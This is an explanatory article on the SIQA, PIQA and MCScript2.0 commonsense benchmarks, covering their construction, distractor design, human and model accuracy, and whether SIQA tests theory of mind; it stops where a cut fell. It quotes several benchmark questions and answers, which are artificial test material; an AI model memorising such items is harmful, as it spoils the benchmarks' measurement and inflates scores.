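# SIQA, PIQA and MCScript2.0: what three commonsense benchmarks test

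## What the three question sets ask, and how accuracy is read

SIQA, PIQA and MCScript2.0 are multiple-choice question sets from 2019 and 2020 that researchers use to test language models for commonsense knowledge, the everyday knowledge that people share and rarely state. For example, a spill needs mopping up, a tin can makes a poor pillow, and a cake goes into the oven before anyone eats it. SIQA (Social Intelligence QA) covers people's motives and feelings, PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) covers objects and what people can do with them, and MCScript2.0 covers the usual course of everyday activities such as baking or eating out. A model's score on each set is its accuracy, the percentage of questions on which it picks the option marked correct. Researchers still report these scores. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) counts PIQA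 among the usual measures of commonsense reasoning but warns that some sets of this kind are outdated.

### Knowledge that people seldom write down

The field has no settled definition of commonsense knowledge. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, surveyed the literature and found that almost all recent work relies on a 2004 description of it as "the millions of basic facts and understandings possessed by most people". Because that is broad enough to include school geography, they distinguish commonsense from "referenced" knowledge, the kind found in encyclopedias, laws and textbooks. The best test they found was whether a person could learn the fact from their own experience. By that test, about 27% of the questions they sampled from CommonsenseQA, another well-known set, and about 56% of those from its successor were not about commonsense. They did not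 apply the test to SIQA, PIQA or MCScript2.0.

People seldom write down what everyone knows, so a program that learns only from text has difficulty acquiring common sense. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this mismatch between the world and its description in text "reporting bias". Their extraction program found almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. They traced the pattern to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and leave out what the listener can fill in. They added that people also prefer to talk about interesting things.

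Despite reporting bias, text still conveys some everyday facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that writers presuppose them. Someone who writes that both legs hurt implies that people normally have two, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested large models on the typical colors of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias, though color is a simple property and the result need not carry over to others. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that models rate impossible events low because such events hardly occur in text, but have more trouble telling unlikely events from likely ones because text covers unlikely events often. Many wrong options in the three sets describe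 things that could happen but normally don't.

### One question from each set

*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced SIQA as a test of social knowledge, which here means reasoning about people's motives, reactions and next actions. In one question, Alex has spilled freshly made food all over the floor. The model is asked "What will Alex want to do next?" and chooses between "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess". All three are physically possible, so picking "mop up" takes some idea of what an adult wants after spilling food.

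In *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020), each question is a goal and the two answers are ways of reaching it. For the goal "Make an outdoor pillow", both solutions involve blowing into something and closing it with a rubber band, but one uses a tin can and the other a trash bag. The rest of the wording is the same, so the choice depends on knowing that a bag is flexible and a can is not. Bisk and colleagues saw reporting bias as the central obstacle in physical commonsense, because hardly anyone writes, for example, that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

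MCScript2.0 tests script knowledge. A script is the "predetermined, stereotyped sequence of actions" that defines a familiar situation. Platts, in *It's in the script*, quotes this definition from *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), the book by the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson that later work cites. They had introduced scripts in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) to account for knowledge about mundane situations, and described a program, SAM, that used them to understand text. The standard example is the restaurant. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975), listed its roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and divided it into entering, ordering, eating and leaving, where each action makes the next one possible. A storyteller who has mentioned a restaurant can refer to "the waitress" without introducing her, because the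 audience knows from the script that a restaurant has one.

Psychologists soon checked whether people really share such scripts. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, used a three-line story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Readers can say whether John ate and whether he got a bill, although the story mentions neither. The researchers also asked 33 students to list what people do in a restaurant. Of the 730 actions they listed, only four appeared on just one student's list. A multiple-choice question about a script has a single right answer only if people agree in this way. The students were all Stanford undergraduates, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people in general.

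In *MCScript2.0*, Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019) turned the gaps in such stories into questions by asking about sentences that they then removed. In one story the narrators gather ingredients, preheat the oven, mix a batter and pour it into a pan; later they test the baked cake with a knife. The question begins "When did they put the pan in the oven", and the options are "After eating the cake" and "After mixing the batter". The story never describes the pan going in, so the reader has to infer the step from knowing how baking works. The remaining sentences help somewhat, since they mention baking after the batter and before the cake is ready to eat. A second question on the same story is whether the cake mix or the utensils went into the oven, and answering it requires knowing which objects belong to which step.

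### The figures at release

Each set is divided into training questions for teaching a model, development questions for adjusting it (Bisk and colleagues also call these validation questions), and test questions for the final score. The table gives the human accuracy each team measured and the best model it reported. BERT-large is a language model from Google, RoBERTa-large is a version of BERT that Facebook's AI laboratory trained on more data, and TriAN is a smaller network designed for reading comprehension. PIQA's total is a rounded figure from *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a comparison of human and machine reasoning. A token is roughly a word.

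| | SIQA | PIQA | MCScript2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | A context of about 14 tokens, a question, the options | A goal, the options | A story of about 164 tokens, a question, the options |
| Options | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance accuracy | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Questions | 37,588 | About 21,000 | 19,821 |
| Human accuracy | 86.9% development, 84.4% test | 94.9% development | 97.4% |
| Best model at release | BERT-large: 66.0% development, 64.5% test | RoBERTa-large: 79.2% development, 77.1% test | TriAN: 72% test |

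The model figures are out of date because far stronger models have replaced all three since 2020. The human figures are less dated, but they are not directly comparable with one another.

For SIQA, Sap and colleagues asked three new crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to answer 900 development and 900 test questions drawn at random. For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues used only workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task, and took their majority vote on the development data as the human answer. For MCScript2.0, five student assistants each worked through 60 stories, and the 97.4% is their average. On 20 stories that all five read, pairs of assistants agreed 96.3% of the time on average.

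A majority vote can raise measured human accuracy. If three people each answer 87% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right on 0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 95% of questions. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the same confusing questions, so the true gain is smaller, but the voting method alone could explain part of the gap between SIQA's 87% and PIQA's 95%. Selecting the workers also raises the figure. The problem is common. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes human figures on other language benchmarks that come from majority votes of four or five people, some on only 100 questions.

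Human accuracy is not an upper limit on model accuracy either. Bisk and colleagues found that some of RoBERTa's apparent errors on PIQA were correct, though confirming this took a web search. They thought it reasonable that models trained on large amounts of web text might one day exceed the human score.

### Fine-tuning and zero-shot testing

A score also depends on how the model was trained before the test. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a benchmark's own training questions. Sap and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, which had already learned from books and English Wikipedia, on SIQA's 33,410 training questions with the answers marked. Bisk and colleagues did the same with RoBERTa-large on more than 16,000 PIQA questions. In both cases the model then scored each option separately, and the highest-scoring option counted as its answer. In zero-shot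 testing, the model answers without any training on the benchmark and without seeing solved examples. A zero-shot score therefore reflects what the model had already learned, while a fine-tuned score also includes whatever it learned from the training questions, including the habits of the people who wrote them. BERT-large learned a considerable amount from SIQA's training questions. Its accuracy rose clearly above chance after a few hundred of them and began to level off only after about 20,000. Bisk and colleagues foresaw that somebody might match human accuracy on PIQA through heavy fine-tuning on similar material, and wrote that this was "very much not the point".

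Ostermann and colleagues trained TriAN on MCScript2.0 without a pretrained language model, and gave it facts from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that connects words and short phrases by relations such as "used for". TriAN, which scored 72%, is a weaker kind of system than the other two in the table.

### Adjusting for chance

Random guessing gets about a third of SIQA questions right, because each has three options, and about half of the questions in PIQA and MCScript2.0, which have two. An accuracy of 65% is therefore much further above chance on SIQA than on the other two.

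The usual correction starts from a simple picture. A model knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses the rest. If chance accuracy is *c*, its accuracy is *m* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, which gives *p* = (*m* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The same step turns human accuracy *h* into (*h* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Dividing the model's share by the human share cancels the 1 − *c* and leaves

(model − chance) / (human − chance)

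which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a model that does as well as people did. For the best models at release:

- SIQA, test: (64.5 − 33.3) / (84.4 − 33.3) = 0.61
- PIQA, validation: (79.2 − 50) / (94.9 − 50) = 0.65
- MCScript2.0, test: (72 − 50) / (97 − 50) = 0.47

By raw accuracy, SIQA looks like the hardest of the three, with accuracy 7.5 points lower than on MCScript2.0. After the adjustment, the best model was furthest from human performance on MCScript2.0.

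The order of SIQA and PIQA is much less certain. PIQA's ratio uses validation accuracy because human accuracy was measured on the validation questions, but Bisk and colleagues also chose their training settings by validation score, which inflates that score. With RoBERTa's test accuracy of 77.1% instead, PIQA's ratio drops to 0.60, just below SIQA's. SIQA's ratio is also uncertain, because its human accuracy of 84.4% was measured on 900 questions. Sampling alone gives that figure a margin of about 2.4 points either way, enough to move the ratio between 0.58 and 0.64.

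Scores on the three sets are not directly comparable, even for the same model. BERT-large scored 67.1% on PIQA's validation questions, which is 0.38 of the way from chance to human accuracy, compared with 0.61 on SIQA. Part of that gap exists because Bisk and colleagues used BERT-large itself to find and discard questions that were too easy. MCScript2.0's overall score mixes reading with commonsense, because Ostermann and colleagues labeled only about half of its questions as needing script knowledge, and a reader can find many of the other answers in the story.

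For these reasons, it is safest to compare accuracy within one set, between models tested on the same questions after the same kind of training. Even then, the formula counts all accuracy above chance as knowledge, including any that comes from surface cues, which are features of the wording that point to the right answer without the intended reasoning.

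## SIQA: social questions built from a graph of everyday events

Sap and colleagues based SIQA on ATOMIC, a knowledge graph that most of them had helped to build a year earlier. Crowd workers turned ATOMIC's short event phrases into contexts, and a program turned its categories of inference into questions. SIQA's questions about people therefore depend largely on what ATOMIC records about them.

### The structure of ATOMIC

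*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) describes a graph of everyday events with their likely causes, effects, feelings and wants. The graph starts from 24,313 event phrases, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", which the researchers took from stories, books, Google's counts of common word sequences, and idioms in Wiktionary. "PersonX" and "PersonY" stand for anyone. Where a verb and its details seldom occur together, a blank replaces the details, so "drinks dark roast in the morning" becomes "drinks ___ in the morning".

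For each event, crowd workers wrote inferences of nine kinds, called dimensions. Six concern PersonX, who acts: why X did it, what X needed to do beforehand, how one would describe X, what happens to X as a result, how X feels, and what X wants to do next. The other three concern anyone else involved: what happens to them, how they feel, and what they want to do next. Each entry in the graph links one event to one inference. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", one entry is that X needs to put the coffee in the filter, and another is that Y will be grateful. ATOMIC has about 877,000 such entries.

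The researchers paid people to write these entries because reporting bias makes text a poor source for them. Up to three workers covered each dimension of an event, and each could give up to four answers, so the graph holds several likely answers. For example, a person may have needed to brew coffee or buy it before drinking it, and both answers are acceptable. Other workers checked a sample and accepted 86% of the answers as valid. The rate was 95% for answers about how PersonX feels but only 78% for descriptions of PersonX. A multiple-choice question needs one correct answer, which is harder to choose fairly in the dimensions where people agree less.

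### From an event to a question

The question about Alex and the spilled food began as the ATOMIC event "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". Workers first turned such phrases into sentences by adding names, filling the blanks and correcting the grammar, which gave a sentence about Alex spilling food. A program then took one of the nine dimensions, here what PersonX wants to do next, and produced the question "What will Alex want to do next?"

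In a second task, a worker received the sentence and the question and expanded the sentence into a fuller context. In the Alex example, the worker added that Alex had just prepared the food and that the spill made a huge mess. The worker could also make the question more specific, and then wrote two right answers. For Alex, these were to mop up, and to give up and order takeout.

The extra detail narrows the range of sensible answers. Someone who spills a little water may leave it to dry, but someone whose meal is ruined all over the floor needs to mop it up or make a phone call. Even so, two quite different answers were right for Alex, and the final question could include only one.

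### Two kinds of distractor

SIQA has two kinds of distractors, or wrong answer options. For the first kind, handwritten distractors, the worker who wrote the context also wrote two wrong answers, which were supposed to resemble the right ones in topic, length and style. But people writing wrong answers on purpose fall into habits, such as using negative or outlandish wording, and these leave annotation artifacts, which are surface cues that a model can learn. For example, one question about a woman who has just given birth offers the option "Throw her baby at the wall", which a model can reject for its tone, whatever the question is.

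Sap and colleagues collected the second kind by switching the question. They gave workers the same context with a different but related question and asked for two right answers to it. In the Alex example, the other question was what Alex needed to do before the spill, and the answers included having slippery hands and getting ready to eat. Both fit the story, and workers wrote them as correct answers, but they are wrong when the question is what Alex wants to do afterward. Choosing the option that best matches the context is therefore not enough to single out mopping up.

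To see whether switching removed the emotional traces of wrong answers, Sap and colleagues scored the words in each group of answers on three scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from powerless to in control. The scores came from a published list of ratings for 20,000 English words. They then compared groups by Cohen's *d*, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the ordinary spread of the scores:

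*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Right answers and question-switched answers differed by a *d* of at most 0.1, in either direction, on every scale. Handwritten distractors differed more from right answers. A common rule of thumb treats a *d* under 0.2 as small. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.1 means that a random answer from the higher group outscores one from the lower group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Emotional tone alone would hardly help a model spot a switched answer.

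The check covers only tone, though, averaged over single words. Switched answers could still differ from right ones in length, specificity or grammatical form, since answers about the past and the future often use different verb forms. Measuring accuracy with the question hidden would show how much such cues help.

A recent result from another benchmark supports the idea behind switching. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) examined Social-IQ, a set of questions about videos that is unrelated to SIQA despite the similar name. For 1,264 questions, the researchers swapped in options that were right answers to other questions. This made little difference to overall difficulty for the language models they tested, but two models that take in video and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni and HumanOmniV2, did worse on those questions. The researchers thought the likely reason was that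 the swapped-in answers are true of what happens in the video. Such answers can mislead a model that attends to the scene, and it can rule them out only by attending to the question as well.

### Choosing the options and checking the answers

At this point each question had two right answers and four wrong ones. Sap and colleagues kept one right answer, chosen at random, and the two wrong answers that it least entailed. A statement entails whatever follows from it. If the right answer is that Alex will mop up, an option saying that Alex will clean the floor follows from it, so that option cannot serve as a wrong answer.

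Three workers then answered each question without being told which option was right, and five more did the same for the development and test questions. The option that a majority chose became the official answer, and the researchers discarded questions without a majority. They also applied light adversarial filtering to the development and test questions, removing some that a classifier could answer easily.

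Majority voting can miss questions that have two defensible answers. Three voters fail to reach a majority only when each picks a different option, and five fail only when they split two, two and one. If nobody picks the third option, an odd number of voters always produces a majority. A question that divides people evenly between two options can therefore pass, with an official answer that different voters might have reversed. Human accuracy of 84% to 87% on the finished set suggests that some such questions remain, although careless clicking would also lower the figure.

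Finally, Sap and colleagues split the questions into training, validation and test sets. Several contexts can come from one ATOMIC event, and a model trained on one might recognize another, so they put each context in the same set as its source event. ATOMIC's own split already kept together events that share their first two content words. This keeps near copies of the test questions out of the training set, but ATOMIC itself still has entries on the events behind the test questions. *Identify, Align, and Integrate* (2021) therefore expected ATOMIC to suit SIQA better than other knowledge graphs.

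### Six types of question

SIQA reduces ATOMIC's nine dimensions to six question types by combining the separate versions of wants, reactions and effects for the main person and for others. The counts below cover the 1,954 development questions and come from *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022), a later study of how well language models answer them. The proportions in the whole set are nearly the same.

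| Type | Typical question | ATOMIC entry for "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" | About the main person | About others | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | What will Alex want to do next? | X adds cream and sugar | 338 | 230 | 29% |
| Reactions | How would Kai feel afterwards? | Y will be appreciative | 223 | 192 | 21% |
| Descriptions | How would you describe Casey? | X is helpful | 287 | – | 15% |
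| Motivations | Why did Jordan do this? | X wanted to be helpful | 238 | – | 12% |
| Needs | What does Remy need to do before this? | X needs to put the coffee in the filter | 228 | – | 12% |
| Effects | What will happen to Tracy? | X gets thanked | 99 | 119 | 11% |

The question types require different inferences. Wants questions are about what a person will choose to do next, and a good answer usually follows from the situation and the person's role in it. Effects questions are about what happens to a person, whether or not they choose it. Reactions questions are about how the event would make a person feel, and motivations questions are about the purpose behind it. Needs questions are about a step that must have come before the event. Descriptions questions are about a person's character, which the reader has to guess from a single act.

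More than a quarter of the development questions (541) are about someone other than the main character, so the reader must keep track of who did what to whom. Some questions about the main character also require this. In one, Kai gives Ash some bread so that they can make a sandwich, and the question is how Kai would feel. Two of the three options, feeling good about getting something to eat and feeling appreciative, fit Ash instead.

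### Wrong time and wrong person

Sap and colleagues noticed two patterns in the mistakes of their best model, BERT-large. Sometimes the model chose an answer that fit the story at the wrong time. Asked what happens after Remy checks in with the concierge, it picked "arrive at a hotel", which Remy must have done before checking in. Other times the answer fit the wrong person. When Aubrey loses to Alex at arm wrestling, Aubrey probably feels ashamed, but the model attributed that feeling to Alex.

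Question-switched distractors lead to these mistakes because an answer to a related question is often right for another moment or another person. BERT-large made them even after training on many questions that depend on these distinctions. Sap and colleagues suspected that the model had learned which words tend to go together in contexts and answers, without working out the order of events or the people's roles. From its learning curve, they estimated that BERT-large would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80%. The obstacle turned out to be the model, since by 2021 a newer one, fine-tuned on SIQA's existing training questions, had reached 83% on the test set.

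Language models newer than BERT still confused the people in a story. In the 2022 study, Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, by showing it up to 35 solved questions of the same type before each new one. It was 5 to 15 points more accurate on questions about the main person than on questions about others. In one story Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which would make sense for Aubrey. The right answer was to let Aubrey know that Tracy appreciated the help. In March 2023 the researchers added GPT-4, which was still 7 points worse on questions about secondary characters. They suggested that most text follows one protagonist and describes that person's thoughts more than anyone else's, so a model trained on text gets fewer examples of what the others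 feel. Both models are now old, so these results don't show what current language models can do.

In the last preprint of the SIQA paper, Sap and colleagues contradict themselves about which question types were hard for BERT-large. In the main text, they write that it did better on motivations and needs, and worse on effects, descriptions and wants. In the caption to their chart of accuracy by type, they count effects among the easier types, along with motivations. The two passages are consistent only in rating motivations as easy and wants and descriptions as hard.

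The GPT-3 results do not settle the matter. GPT-3 did comparatively well on motivations and on effects on the main person, which supports the caption, but it did worst on needs, which the SIQA paper calls easy. Small samples may explain part of this. The development set has 218 effects questions, so an accuracy of about 66% has a margin of roughly 6 points either way from sampling alone. For the 99 that concern the main person, the margin is over 9 points. Descriptions may be hard because of the data itself, since other workers accepted ATOMIC's descriptions less often than any other type of entry.

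### Whether SIQA tests theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions, desires and feelings to other people, and to recognize that these may differ from one's own and from the facts. In 2022, Sap and colleagues treated SIQA as a test of part of this ability. They called success on it necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind, since a model could answer the questions without having it.

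Psychologists have stricter standards for such a test. Quesque and Rossetti set out two criteria in 2020, which *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) both use. A valid task must require the person taking it to separate somebody else's mental state from their own knowledge of the world, and it must rule out simpler explanations for a right answer, such as learned associations between words.

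The classic task that meets the first criterion is the false-belief test. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and then Ann moves it to a box. A child who is asked where Sally will look, and answers from their own knowledge, wrongly says the box. SIQA's contexts rarely set up such a gap between what a character knows and what the reader knows. Alex can see the mess as well as the reader can, so the reader can imagine spilling a meal and ask what anyone would want next.

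Of the six question types, only motivations and reactions are plainly about mental states, and they make up a third of the development questions. Sap and colleagues made the same division in ATOMIC, where they classified intents and feelings as mental states and wants as events. Counting wants as mental states too brings the share to 62%. Needs questions depend on the usual order of events, the same kind of knowledge that MCScript2.0 tests with baking and restaurants. Nobody has to consider Remy's thoughts to know that guests arrive at a hotel before they check in. Many effects questions are about ordinary consequences. Descriptions involve judging the person from outside, though calling someone caring does assume something about their motives.

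Even these questions seldom require readers to set aside what they themselves know. In the closest published example, Jordan leans toward Tracy to tell her a secret, and the correct answer to why is to make sure that no one else could hear. A person who reasons it through has to consider what bystanders might learn by listening. But secrets and not being overheard appear together so often in ordinary writing that a model could connect them by association, so the question fails the second criterion.

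Early results also suggest that SIQA and false-belief tests measure different things. Sap and colleagues tested GPT-4 on both SIQA and ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories modeled on Sally and Ann. Without seeing any solved examples, GPT-4 answered 79% of a sample of SIQA questions correctly, against 33% by chance. On ToMi's questions about what characters believe, it got 59%, against 50% by chance. The researchers noted that the 79% may be too high, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-4's training data included some test data from a larger collection that contains SIQA's development questions.

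Sap and colleagues reasonably argued that surface patterns make a test easier, so a model that fails despite them gives stronger evidence of a weakness. This argument supports conclusions only from failure, and GPT-3's failure on SIQA turned out to depend partly on the form of the test. GPT-3 had scored each option without seeing the others. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) compared this method with showing the model all three options, as people see them, and found improvements of up to 24% on SIQA. The gap between strong models and people largely disappeared, which undermined the case that the low scores had revealed a lack of social intelligence. High scores are also weak evidence of social intelligence, because models may be relying on surface patterns.

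Recent work tends to treat SIQA as related to theory-of-mind tests but distinct from them. *Social Genome* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of social reasoning about videos, calls SIQA a key text benchmark for characters' motivations, intents and actions, and discusses tests of characters' goals and beliefs separately. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, treats theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social intelligence as connected but distinct. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (2025), Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues audited SIQA together with ToMi and a test about social blunders. They objected that the scoring of all three rewards the form of a model's output over the reasoning behind it, a problem covered by the second criterion.

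A false-belief story alone does not satisfy that criterion either. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports experiments on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, two newer sets with chains of beliefs about beliefs. Models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned through trial and reward to answer questions four levels deep, and beat the much larger GPT-4o on some benchmarks. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer made comparable gains on many of the benchmarks without producing intelligible reasoning. Plain fine-tuning on solved examples also worked surprisingly well, so the researchers doubt that these sets test only inference about mental states.

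## PIQA: physical questions built from do-it-yourself instructions

SIQA's questions came from ATOMIC's fixed categories. Bisk and colleagues doubted that a scheme of labels could work for physical knowledge, because everyday objects have so many uses. They collected the knowledge as ordinary sentences, and crowd workers wrote every goal and both of its solutions. The main difficulty was getting the workers to think beyond the obvious.

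### Why the workers got links to Instructables

In a first trial, workers had to name a task and a tool for it, with no other prompt. Reporting bias dominated the results. People thought of the typical way to reach a goal and then chose a tool from the kitchen (forks and knives) or the garage (hammers and drills). They rarely considered the hundreds of other things in their homes, such as sidewalk chalk or shower curtains. A benchmark made from these answers would have covered the best-known uses of a few tools, which are the uses most likely to appear in a language model's training text.

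Bisk and colleagues therefore gave each worker a link to a project on instructables.com, where users post instructions for anything from cooking to car repair, usually with pictures of each step and a list of tools. The projects came from six categories: costume, outside, craft, home, food and workshop. Their goals are rare but not strange. For example, few people have made a backpack out of duct tape, but most know duct tape well enough to picture how to do it.

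Instructions also build on one another, so a worker who describes a late step has to say what must already be in place. The researchers asked for two questions per project, hoping one would come from later in the process.

### The goal, the solution and the trick

The form told workers to glance at the project for inspiration and not to summarize it. One sample project made three products out of a single sock. For each question, the worker filled in three fields:

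- **Goal:** the result that somebody wants, described so that it makes sense without the project page.
- **Solution:** what the worker would tell a person who wants that result. The form encouraged clever solutions as long as they were correct.
- **Trick:** a similar answer that is wrong and would lead the person to make a mistake.

In PIQA, the wrong solution is called the trick. Workers usually made it by altering their own correct solution. Some added a negation or changed a number, and many swapped a key action or object for a related one that would not do the job. Workers saw a warning on the form against obvious tricks, such as replacing cooking oil with motor oil. A button highlighted the words that differed between the two solutions, which made workers considerably faster and more accurate.

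Since the trick starts from the right answer, the two share a topic, a writer and most of their wording. This removes much of the difference in tone that made SIQA's handwritten distractors easier to spot, but an altered sentence may read less naturally than the original. One published trick for separating an egg begins "place the water bottle and press it against the yolk", where the right solution has "squeeze" instead of "place". Using "place" without saying where is slightly odd English, and a model may detect that without knowing anything about suction.

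To qualify to write questions, workers had to tell well-formed pairs of goals and solutions from underspecified ones more than 80% of the time. Other workers then checked each batch, and the researchers dropped questions with low agreement and writers whose work often led to disagreement. Many of the dropped questions had a correct answer but required expert knowledge, such as special woodworking terms, which the researchers did not count as commonsense. In practice, commonsense in PIQA means whatever a group of crowd workers could agree on. Finally, the researchers applied an adversarial filtering algorithm called AFLite.

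Because PIQA's questions were built from do-it-yourself instructions, a model is likely to get more help from step-by-step guides than from ATOMIC, whose links between events and feelings resemble the questions far less.

### What a reader needs to know

Like the outdoor pillow, most of the published examples depend on one physical fact that neither solution mentions.

| Goal | Right solution | Trick | Deciding fact |
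|---|---|---|---|
| Make a hard-shelled taco | Put the filling into the shell | Put the filling onto the shell | The shell is curved and has an inside |
| Find something lost on the carpet | Put a hair net over the end of the vacuum | Put a solid seal over the end | Air passes through a net, but the lost object does not |
| Separate a yolk with a water bottle | Squeeze the bottle, then release it | Place the bottle, then keep pushing | A squeezed bottle draws in the yolk when it springs back |
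| Remove strawberry stems with a straw | Push from the bottom | Push from the top | The stem is at the top, so the straw must come from below |

The taco and strawberry questions are about spatial relations, others depend on whether one step comes before or after another, and some involve unusual uses of objects. In one of these, the correct way to add feet to a coaster is to cut four slices from a glue stick and glue them on. Hardly anyone has done this, but a person who knows what a glue stick looks like can picture the slices and see that they would work.

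Some questions have two workable solutions, and the reader has to choose the more convenient one. One question asks how to keep all the clocks in the house accurate. In one solution, a person stands by a solar clock and yells out the time while somebody else goes from clock to clock and adjusts them. The other is to replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones and check the batteries once a year. Both would work, so the reader can't choose by physics alone and needs a sense of how much trouble people will go to, which is closer to the social knowledge in SIQA than to knowledge of materials.

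### Similar length and similar words

Bisk and colleagues compared right solutions with tricks to check that they were not easy to tell apart by their form. Both average 21.3 words, and their length distributions are nearly identical. Their nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs each overlap by at least 85%. The most common adjectives describe states such as dry, clean and hot, or shapes such as small, sharp and flat, so the vocabulary is mostly physical, as the researchers intended.

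A model would gain almost nothing by always picking the longer answer. The vocabulary check is weaker evidence, because a word can occur in both groups and still be much more frequent in one of them. The check therefore doesn't show how many questions a model can answer from the solutions alone.

### Edit distance and single-word changes

The two solutions to a question are often almost identical. Bisk and colleagues measured this with edit distance, the smallest number of words that must be replaced, inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. In the taco question, the solutions differ only in "onto" and "into", so the distance is 1. In a question about protecting the nonstick finish of a muffin pan, one solution uses "paper liners" and the other "grease and flour". Turning the first phrase into the second takes two replacements and one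 insertion, so the distance is 3.

About 60% of PIQA's pairs have a distance of 1 or 2. Solutions average 21 words, so the two solutions in a typical pair of this kind share more than nine-tenths of their wording. RoBERTa tended to do somewhat worse as the distance grew, even though a larger difference gives a model more words to use. This is likely because distant pairs often compare two whole methods, as in the clock question, while close pairs test one fact.

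When the two options in a PIQA question differ by one word, a wrong answer helps show what the model lacks. The options in the taco question differ only in "into" and "onto", so a model that gets it wrong has failed to distinguish what those words mean for a folded shell. Researchers can therefore group such questions by the word that changes and calculate accuracy for each word. The cause of an error is hard to find in SIQA because the options differ in so many ways.

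Bisk and colleagues did this for RoBERTa, which scored 79.2% on the validation questions as a whole:

| Word that differs | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|
| spoon | 90% |
| water | 75% |
| freeze | 66% |
| before, after, top, bottom | close to chance (50%) |

The PIQA paper attributes the gap between "spoon" and "water" to the number of properties that matter for each. Workers usually replaced a spoon with a fork, a knife or a toothpick, all of which are sharp or have prongs, so knowing one fact about spoons helps with many of these questions. They replaced water with milk, alcohol and other household liquids, and what goes wrong depends on the task. RoBERTa did worse than average on "water" even though about 300 training questions depended on that word.

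The figures for single words are rough. If "water" is as common among the roughly 2,000 validation questions as it is in training, the answer depends on it in fewer than 40 of them, and sampling error alone is about 14 points either way. RoBERTa's 75% on "water" is within that margin of its overall accuracy. The results for "before", "after", "top" and "bottom" are more reliable as a group, because all four words express relations and accuracy on each is far below the average.

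High accuracy on questions containing a word does not prove that the model has learned about the object. If "spoon" is usually in the right solution and "fork" in the trick, a fine-tuned model can learn to choose the solution with "spoon". This habit would help less with "before" and "after" if each is right about as often as the other. That may partly explain why RoBERTa made almost no progress on those words, though the training questions helped it a good deal elsewhere. Like RoBERTa's overall score, these percentages are out of date.

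### Whether text can teach physical knowledge

Bisk and colleagues built PIQA partly to support the view that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. They pointed out that RoBERTa did well where the right solution was typical and had probably appeared in its training text, but struggled with new combinations of familiar objects, such as the glue stick and the coaster. In their conclusion, they wrote that knowledge should come from interaction with the world and "eventually be communicated with language". They hoped that language models with some physical knowledge would give robots a starting point to refine by acting.

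Models have since overtaken people on PIQA, as Bisk and colleagues thought they might. In November 2026 LLM Reference, a website that collects scores from developers' own documents, listed 96.0% for a model from the Chinese company Baidu, against 94.9% for people, although leaked questions can inflate such scores. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the model, which was pretrained on 33.5 trillion tokens. It was given five solved examples before each question, without the heavy fine-tuning that Bisk and colleagues had imagined. The score weakens PIQA as evidence that language models cannot answer written questions about everyday physics. It does not test the claim that interaction is the right way to learn, since choosing between two sentences requires no action.

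If learning only from text is what limits models on PIQA, adding images or video should help. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* They used VideoBERT, trained on about 300,000 cooking videos and the speech in them, and VisualBERT, trained on photographs with captions. For each, they also trained a version on the same words without the visual input, so that any difference between the two came from that input. They trained three kinds of small classifier on top of each model to answer PIQA's questions.

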